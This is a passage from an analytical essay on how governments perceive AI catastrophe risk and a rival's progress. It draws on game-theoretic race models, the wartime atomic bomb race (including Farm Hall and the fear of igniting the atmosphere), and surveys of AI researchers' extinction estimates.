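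If a government thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, *C* is 2. That government is in Trust if it believes the risk is 15%, and in Preemption if it believes the risk is 5%. So the case for a moratorium may depend on where the 15% comes from. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, choosing a compromise between median estimates of about 5% for extinction and higher figures for a broader range of disasters. But the model requires governments' beliefs about the risk, and the surveys measure, at best, those of researchers.

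The capability gap also affects which game the states are in. Suppose *C* is 2 and the risk is 15%, but one state has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both chose the same pace. The game then moves from Trust to Subversion, and the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and to a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and new government AI safety institutes.

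This evidence is a poor substitute for measuring what either government believes. The letter and the poll show what signatories and the American public think. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, employs two of the paper's seven authors. The official actions are better evidence because governments took them. But signing a declaration is easy, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Hardly any of the evidence concerns Beijing specifically, though the moratorium would need Beijing's consent.

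Even a perfect record of growing alarm would not be enough to identify which world we are in. It could show that *C* had risen, but not whether *C* had passed 1.6. The alarm might also have grown without any change in *C*, because people can become more worried when they think a catastrophe is more likely, even if they don't think it would be worse. The model doesn't capture that change because it holds the likelihood fixed at 15%. Roussel and colleagues leave it to future work to give the two states different beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be.

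### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and capability can vary over a range twice as wide as safety can. Their formulas then give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

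A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose its safety level for the average case, which in this example doesn't justify any risk. Under private knowledge the danger again comes from weak teams, but when everything is public it comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team can gain by cutting corners to overtake it, so a narrower lead forces the leader to take more risk.

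In this model, ignorance of all capabilities is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge. Private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge, as in the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5 and a narrower range of capabilities.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) always wins. Here a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state whose score is 0.3 above its rival's wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 95% when it is 10.

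Public information about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead settles it, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Their results also suggest that the warning about too much information depends partly on assuming a highly decisive race. Whether news about a rival would lead a government to compete less or to cut safety therefore depends on how much it thinks luck matters in AI research.

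### Knowing whether the rival will stop

The states in these models choose a level of safety once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study two firms that can stop advancing at any moment but can't restart. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. The danger continues as long as either firm is advancing. Both firms know how dangerous the technology is, so the beliefs that matter are the ones they hold about each other.

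If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology had frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

If the news arrives late, the first firm to stop loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing its own plan. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That is a long delay, because a race in this example leads to disaster after one unit of time on average.

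Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be irrational and never stop. If the average delay is two units of time, their formulas give three zones in the same example:

- If each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being rational, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
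- Above about 17%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. If each gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the probability is at most about 4%.

These percentages are low because the danger is great. If the technology is only 60% as dangerous, the first zone extends to about 38%. A firm's belief about the danger therefore affects how much trust it needs, so an analyst would have to measure both that belief and the firm's trust.

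Faster monitoring can also make stopping less likely. Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If the average monitoring delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it is below about 0.6 units, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will quickly follow. A treaty that shortens the delay only to the middle range could therefore leave two distrustful rivals worse off.

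A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again while safety research advances. It focuses on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or a safe pace can be an equilibrium, and at high risk only a safe pace can. In the KU Leuven model, two equally capable states go through the same sequence, from Preemption to Trust to Safe Harmony, as the harm from a catastrophe increases. A safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

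### When both sides would rather hold back

Rivals can also be wrong about what the other side wants. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis explains how this can happen without malice. A state that arms for its own protection makes others less safe, and the effect is strongest when they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction hard, since a data centre that trains models to find and fix software flaws can also train models to exploit them. Each side sees the other's preparations and may conclude that its rival wants to win regardless of the consequences.

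The threshold model shows the harm that such a "perceptual dilemma" (Plous's term) can do. Let *W* and *L* be 1 and *D* be 9, so that *p\** is 10%. Both governments privately believe that the risk of catastrophe is 15%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5%.

| | Both hold back | This side builds alone | The other side builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's real payoffs, at 15% | 0 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.35 |
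| The payoffs its rival imagines it has, at 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |

The governments imagine the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma when the real ones are those of a Stag Hunt. Each expects the other to build regardless, so it builds too, because a payoff of −1.35 is better than −2.2. Both end up with −1.35 when they could have had 0, although each made the best choice given its beliefs.

We can work out how much confidence in the rival's restraint would have changed the outcome. A government does 0.5 better by holding back than by building if its rival holds back, but 0.85 worse if its rival builds. Let *q* be the probability the government gives to its rival holding back. It should hold back if 0.5*q* is greater than 0.85(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 0.85/1.35, or about 63%.

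The required confidence falls quickly as the perceived risk rises. It is about 90% if both governments put the risk at 11%, 44% at 20%, and 26% at 30%. So an agreement becomes possible once the perceived risk passes *p\**, but just above that threshold each side has to be nearly certain of the other. The required confidence also depends on *L*. At a risk of 15%, a government that thinks losing would be three times as bad as winning would be good needs 77% confidence instead of 63%.

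Before it holds back, a government needs to be confident that its rival has Stag Hunt preferences and that the rival trusts it enough to hold back too. If it is 80% sure of the rival's preferences, and thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival with those preferences would trust it enough, the probability that the rival holds back is only 56%, so the government builds. For the same reason, correcting one side's mistake may achieve nothing. If Washington learns that Beijing would rather hold back, but knows that Beijing still expects Washington to build, it should expect Beijing to build.

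The economist John Harsanyi developed the standard treatment of such uncertainty in 1967 and 1968. In a game of incomplete information, each player has a "type", which includes its preferences, and knows its own type but has only probabilities for the other's. Harsanyi usually assumed that these probabilities come from a common starting point, so players disagree only because they have seen different evidence. In the example, suppose both governments know that each has some chance of being the Stag Hunt type. If that chance is at least 63%, there is an equilibrium in which Stag Hunt types hold back. But however high the chance is, there is also an equilibrium in which both governments build, whatever their types.

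*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a state that may soon have a decisive advantage from AI. The state knows whether it would use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. The rival must estimate the state's intentions as well as the dangers of the technology. Both sides have an interest in signals that could distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one.

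Peter Bennett's hypergames, introduced in 1977, drop the common starting point. Each player has its own picture of the game and may be unaware that the other's is different. This describes the two governments in the table better than Harsanyi's approach does, because neither government gives any probability to the truth. It also suggests that the mistake could last. Each government sees the other build, as it predicted, and becomes no less sure of its prediction. Even a government that was unsure which type of rival it faced would learn nothing from seeing it build, because both types would. It would need to see something that a rival with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences would not do, such as accepting inspections that would expose a secret programme.

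A government whose own preferences are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma would make the same choice whatever it believed about its rival's preferences. Analysts should therefore first find out whether a government's own estimate of the risk is above *p\**, and study its beliefs about its rival only if it is.

Some errors may prevent harm. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. That would lead them to underestimate the risk from rogue AI, but also make them less likely to start a preventive war to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first. A campaign that convinced a government that superintelligence is powerful but not that it is dangerous could increase the government's incentives both to race and to attack.

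### Ranges instead of exact numbers

A government's exact estimate of the risk of catastrophe often doesn't matter, because its best choice changes only at a threshold, *p\**. If a catastrophe is between 9 and 99 times as bad as winning is good, *p\** is between 1% and 10%. An analyst who knows only that a government puts the risk between 15% and 30% can then conclude that it has Stag Hunt preferences, because that whole range is above *p\**.

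People may also find a threshold question easier to answer. An official who can't choose between 12% and 25% might say without hesitation that the risk is more than one in ten. Estimates that vary from one interview to the next may still all fall on the same side of the threshold.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use ranges of values to test whether two states would keep an agreement. They set the value of the agreement at 1, and of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If one state cheats, the agreement collapses and a race follows. The value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning. The agreement is stable if this product is less than 1.

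Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that a race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable if a cheat's chance of winning is below 74%, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. A higher risk or a lower value of winning makes the agreement more stable, so Aarne and Petrie only need to check the least favourable case.

The conclusion depends on the assumed range. If winning is worth 2, the limit on the cheat's chance falls from 74% to about 56%, and Aarne and Petrie admit that their analysis is sensitive to this value. Their lower limit of 10%, like the KU Leuven figure, relies on a survey of researchers. They add that governments would be unlikely to negotiate such an agreement unless they saw a serious risk. That is a fair reason to ignore very low estimates among governments that are already negotiating, but it isn't evidence that a government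 would start negotiating.

A range also fails to show which game an actor is in when it contains the threshold. Suppose interviews suggest that a government puts the risk between 5% and 15%, and *p\** is 10%. The government may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and the midpoint of the range is on the border between them. More interviews that narrowed the range to between 8% and 12% would make the estimate much more precise but still wouldn't show which game it is. Uncertainty about how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be makes this worse. If that figure could be anywhere from 4 to 49 times the value of winning, *p\** could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, which covers the whole range from 5% to 15%.

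Negotiators in that position might do better to lower the threshold than to keep estimating the other government's belief. In Aarne and Petrie's model, quick detection gives a cheat a smaller head start. If it cuts the cheat's chance of winning to 50%, the agreement is stable at any positive risk of catastrophe, provided winning is worth no more than twice as much as the agreement. The negotiators would then not need to know whether the other government put the risk at 5% or 15%, though they would still need to know how much it wanted to win.

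## The wartime race for the atomic bomb

The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. When Germany lost the war, the Allies captured its papers and physicists. Historians can therefore compare what each side believed about the other with what the other was doing, which nobody can yet do for an AI race.

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. A fission bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which forms in a nuclear reactor. In the summer of 1942 the United States moved from laboratory research to large-scale production, in what became the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves.

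### Allied estimates of German progress

American scientists had good evidence that Germany was interested in fission. Houghton (2013) assembles much of it from the archives in *The Principal Uncertainty*. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In January 1940 the physicist Peter Debye arrived from Berlin, where the authorities had forced him out of his institute, and reported that nearly every German expert on fission was now going in and out of it. Germany also captured a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful for building a reactor.

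None of this showed how far the Germans had got. American scientists mostly estimated German progress by comparison with their own programme. In June 1942 the chemist Harold Urey argued that it was unsafe to assume the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. He assumed they had a one-year lead and estimated that an American plant for separating uranium would take two years, so a German plant would be running by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner similarly calculated that Germany would have enough material for at least one bomb by then. Arthur Compton, who led the early American bomb work, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

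The only part of Urey's calculation that concerned Germany was its head start, which was a guess. The rest came from the American timetable, so good news from American laboratories made the German threat look worse. Houghton uses this to explain why the alarm peaked in mid-1942, when most of the evidence about Germany was already old. American scientists had just found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought and would be more powerful, and they reasoned that if they could build one, the Germans could too.

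Allied scientists relied partly on rumour to judge Germany's progress. In June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard passed on a report that Germany had achieved a chain reaction, though no German reactor ever sustained one. He had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from a German physicist's son. By mid-July Compton was writing of "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, and had calculated how much radioactive material Germany could soon put into bombs each day.

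That December, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American military research, reported to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff. He told them that they had almost no real information about German progress, but that Germany might well be six months or a year ahead. His report, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), asked for at least $315 million to continue the American project.

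Urey wrote about what was unsafe to assume, Compton about what the Americans dared not discount, and Bush about what was possible. These statements are not necessarily estimates of what was likely, because a careful planner may prepare for something they consider improbable. Compton also wanted the American programme to move faster, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

Still, at least some of the fear was real. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit recalled after the war that scientists on the project had expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on Chicago on Christmas Day 1942, and that some had sent their families to the country. Sending their families away is better evidence that they believed in the danger than any memorandum asking for money.

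In January 1944 Groves wrote to the British field marshal John Dill that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he refused to treat the question as settled until someone had explained away the repeated reports that Germany had enough uranium. Someone judging his beliefs only by his conduct would have thought he expected a German bomb.

### What Germany was doing, and how the Allies found out

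German researchers told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government then gave up on building one, according to the introduction to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Small-scale work on reactors continued. Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war and 200 or 300 million on rockets.

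Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb six months before Bush wrote that it might be a year ahead. Roosevelt had approved the move to full-scale production in the same month that the Germans gave up. A history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, dates the American lead even earlier, from about 1941. In January of that year the physicist Walther Bothe made an error that led Germany to rule out graphite for its reactors and rely on expensive heavy water instead. American scientists had begun to keep their results secret, so the Germans couldn't find the mistake by reading the journals.

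British intelligence correctly concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was going nowhere, before the Americans did. The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. An opinion piece from the Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to as early as the summer of 1943 and criticises the Americans for not accepting what the British told them. Some claim that the spy Paul Rosbaud reported the German decision in 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* notes that there is little documentation for this. The Americans had reason to be cautious, since spies might also see no factory if the enemy had hidden it well.

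To settle the matter, Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists with Goudsmit as its scientific head, into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its members questioned physicists, searched laboratories and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers, as HistoryNet recounts. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German materials and scientists.

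The Allies had to invade Europe to establish what Germany had been doing more than two years earlier. Governments in an AI race can't count on a similar opportunity. Unlike Groves, they can test many of their rivals' systems, because AI companies sell them to the public, but those tests reveal little about the systems that a company or an army keeps to itself.

American intelligence overestimated Germany during the war but underestimated the Soviet Union after it. The consensus was that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1953, and they tested one in 1949. According to Houghton, many of the estimates again relied on the American and German experience, with no information from inside the Soviet Union. Because this habit led to errors in both directions, an analyst cannot correct for it by lowering every estimate of a rival's progress.

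### Farm Hall

The Germans were just as wrong about the Allies. From July 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others, who refused to believe it.

In the annotated transcript in Physics Today (1995), Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When he heard that it hadn't, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. Hahn said he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. They accepted the news only after hearing the official announcement at nine o'clock.

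This disbelief is good evidence of what the scientists had believed about the Allies, because people are seldom astonished by something they thought likely. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995), in *Bomb Apologetics*, infer that the scientists had thought themselves far ahead. According to Time, Goudsmit testified similarly at a Senate hearing after the war, saying that Germany's top physicists had considered such weapons "a hundred years away" and had thought the Allies were even further from success than the Germans were.

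Like Urey, the Germans seem to have judged their enemy's chances by their own. The Americans thought that they could build a bomb and assumed that the Germans could too. Gottstein writes that Heisenberg, by contrast, had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too.

The German scientists had seen some evidence against this. At Farm Hall, Hahn remembered that scientific papers he had received until 1940 showed American interest in the subject. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalled a letter from the same year in which an acquaintance said he was separating isotopes with the American company General Electric. Neither clue had worried them enough to change their minds. No one could have inferred any of this from Germany's failure to build a bomb. As *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*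 (2013) points out, the Germans might have known about the Allied project without believing the reports or passing them to the right people.

Secret recordings are an unusually good way to measure belief because they remove most of the reasons to misreport it, such as impressing an interviewer or misleading a rival. Walther Gerlach, who had taken charge of the German project, told Hahn that they must not say in front of Englishmen that they ought to have done more, which suggests he did not know that Englishmen were listening.

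The scientists also corrected each other, which a less knowledgeable interviewer could not have done. When Weizsäcker said that even the scientists had thought a bomb impossible, Erich Bagge told him this was untrue and reminded him of a meeting he had attended in September 1939, where the physicists had said the work must be done at once.

But the prisoners were still talking in front of one another, and they had reasons to tell themselves a comforting story. Later that evening Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe it, and Bernstein and Cassidy call Weizsäcker's explanation self-serving. The men's remarks at dinner are therefore better evidence than their remarks a few hours later, when they had begun to think about how their failure would look.

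They were also often speaking from memory. Heisenberg recalled that about a year earlier an official had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered "No" with complete conviction. If accurate, this would be direct evidence of what he believed in 1944. He told the story several times at Farm Hall, however, and Wellerstein (2013) found in *Heisenberg's Dresden story* that it changed slightly with each telling. The story may be reliable about the answer he gave, but less so about the details.

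Historians also have to rely on translations for most of these conversations. The listeners translated them into English on the spot and sent the translations to a few senior officials (Europhysics News, 2007). A translator can easily blur the difference between "I doubted it" and "I ruled it out", which matters when estimating a probability. The recordings establish that Heisenberg thought an American bomb improbable, but not whether he would have put the chance at 1% or 15%.

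### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some American scientists also worried about a harm that would not depend on who won the war. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what would happen to the air around an atomic explosion. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, and if that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the question to Compton.

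Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes a 1991 interview with Horgan in which Bethe recalled finding this "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski to study more thoroughly.

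The best-known version of that work is an August 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compares the energy that fusion in air would release at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater, the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the assumption that made a self-sustaining reaction more likely. For instance, in one version of the calculation they assumed that every direct collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction.

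Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but they calculated that a fission bomb would have to consume more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat enough air to those temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely to start.

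The report gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, which the three men called a safety factor, rather than a probability of disaster. A ratio of 2 would mean that the air loses energy twice as fast as fusion supplies it. The remaining risk is that the calculation is wrong, and the report recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The report appeared a year after the first atomic test of July 1945, so it can't show what anyone believed before the test.

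The popular story includes a probability of disaster that comes from Compton through the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Later writers disagree about what she reported, and their figures differ by a factor of nine. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating that the chance was slightly less than one in three million.

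The two versions also describe different things. Three in a million is the highest risk that Compton would accept, while one in three million is his estimate of the risk he was taking. Someone with a limit of three in a million might believe the real risk was zero and carry on, or believe it was one in a thousand and stop.

A limit reflects how bad someone thinks a disaster would be more than how likely they think it is. It corresponds to the threshold *p\** in the simple race model, at which the expected gain from building equals the expected harm. A threshold of three in a million means that the disaster would be about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good, and a threshold of one in three million means that it would be about 3 million times as bad. A minister who says that the government would never accept more than a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe has likewise not said how likely the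 government thinks one is.

There are good reasons to doubt that Compton believed either number during the war. Buck's article appeared fourteen years after the test. Bethe said that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, and it is hard to see how Compton could have got odds from them anyway. In a reply published in the 1970s, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe was not a neutral witness, since he thought the story was nonsense and wanted to end it. But the disagreement over whether the figure was a limit or an estimate is enough to make it useless as a measurement.

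Compton is supposed to have told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. This is easier to believe than the number, because a person could remember such a preference for years. But it would have justified stopping only if the Germans stopped too, since a German bomb would have carried the same risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Bethe's own belief is better documented, but his wording varied. Time reported that he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s he wrote that there had been no chance whatever. In 1991 he said his early result was that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", and that he had been completely certain by the time of the test. These phrases may all describe a probability close to zero, but an analyst converting them into numbers might choose anything from one in a thousand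 to zero.

Other people's reactions are even harder to interpret. Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he instantly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Because he already knew about the idea and had heard people joke about it minutes earlier, his moment of fear is weak evidence that he had expected it to happen.

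The physicists could argue about a definite mechanism using well-established facts about nuclear forces and radiation, so a calculation could persuade Teller, who had raised the alarm. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the loss of control over an advanced AI system, so experts will probably disagree about that risk for much longer.

### Work on the bomb after the German threat faded

By the end of 1944 the original reason for the Manhattan Project had almost disappeared, but the project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August.

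Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In November 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the team, told him that the Germans were not working on one, and Rotblat immediately asked to go home. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

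Rotblat's fear of a German bomb had been fading for some time. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that slow American progress suggested the Germans could not be about to finish first. Urey had also judged German progress by the American timetable, but now that timetable was reassuring. Rotblat stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, according to an interview in Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*. His estimate of the German threat could therefore fall a long way without changing what he did, and he left only when it was close to zero.

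Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. These are recollections he published four decades later, but they show that several motives besides fear of Germany could keep the project going.

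The people in charge had other motives too. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked him but was not what made him leave the project. If he remembered it correctly, better news about Germany could never have persuaded Groves to stop. The remark may also help explain Groves's caution about the British intelligence, since an uncertain German threat helped to justify a project he wanted to finish anyway. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a new fear that replaced the old one among the scientists from 1943 onwards, as they began to think about the world after the war.

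An AI race could continue for similar reasons. A government that starts a programme because it fears a rival may come to value it for its military uses, profits or advantage over a third country. To judge whether good news about the rival would slow the race, an analyst therefore has to ask what else the government expects to gain. In December 1944, an analyst who knew only what Washington believed about the German bomb would have had reason to think that the Manhattan Project was about to lose its purpose.

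Even from Rotblat's departure, his colleagues could learn little about his views, because the head of security at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

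## Surveys of AI researchers

People who model an AI race need to estimate how much danger governments perceive, and they often base the estimate on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues derived their 15% risk of catastrophe from such surveys, and Aarne and Petrie based their lower limit of 10% on one. This approach assumes that the surveys measure what researchers believe and that governments believe much the same.

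### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group ran a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on methods still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (early 2026), treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey of experts.

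Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. They had to divide 100% between this and four better outcomes. Each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

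| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

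The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A modeller could therefore use either the median of 5% or the mean of 16% from the first row as the view of AI researchers. In the simple threshold model, *p\** is 5% if a catastrophe is 19 times as bad as winning is good, and about 14% if it is six times as bad. For any *p\** between those values, a modeller who uses the median would place a government in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one who uses the mean would place it in a Stag Hunt.

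The response rate was 15%, so worried researchers might have been overrepresented. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. People who took their first degree in Asia replied somewhat less often and gave higher estimates of the probability of extinction, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimates.

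AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that the result was not due to worried respondents, but it also suggests that 5% may be the answer researchers give when they first consider the question. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%.

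### How much the wording matters

The survey team asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set numbers of years. The first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

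If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, a 50% chance within 17 years means about 4% a year, and within 34 years about 2%. In the RAND model with many rounds, doubling the yearly chance roughly doubles the extra return that restraint must earn in each round, so the form of the question could determine whether a government appears willing to hold back.

The gap is even wider between "all tasks" and "all occupations". When the answers to both ways of asking about dates are combined, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

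Some of these 69 years may come from other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents who were asked about occupations had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks".

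The answers on extinction are closer together but harder to reconcile. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean than those asked about AI in general. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps respondents gave higher estimates because naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

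The question with five outcomes is biased in the other direction, toward low estimates. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%, even though these include extinction and perhaps much else, and the question assumes that very advanced AI exists, which ought to make disaster more likely. Respondents had to divide 100% between the five outcomes, which probably left less for the worst one.

These differences are large enough to change which game an actor is in. In the version of Aldana's model where a harmful AI is nine times as bad as a beneficial one is good, an actor is in a Prisoner's Dilemma below a 10% risk and in Harmony above 14.5%. A government with the median belief from the first row of the table would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The mean from the same row would put it in Harmony, and the mean for the next 100 years would put it just inside the Stag Hunt.

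Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study, which Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

Nobody knows whether AI researchers would react in the same way. AI Impacts doubts that they would, because a researcher who really meant one in a million would presumably round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a reasonable argument against reading 5% as an imprecise way of writing a tiny number. But it doesn't rule out that people who see different examples form different beliefs, in which case neither answer better represents what they really believe.

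### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

The medians in the table are all 5% or 10%, most likely because people with only a vague sense of a probability tend to pick a round number near it. A researcher who says 10% may be unable to tell it from 7% or 14%, but in the model above those three figures lead to different games or are very close to a border between games.

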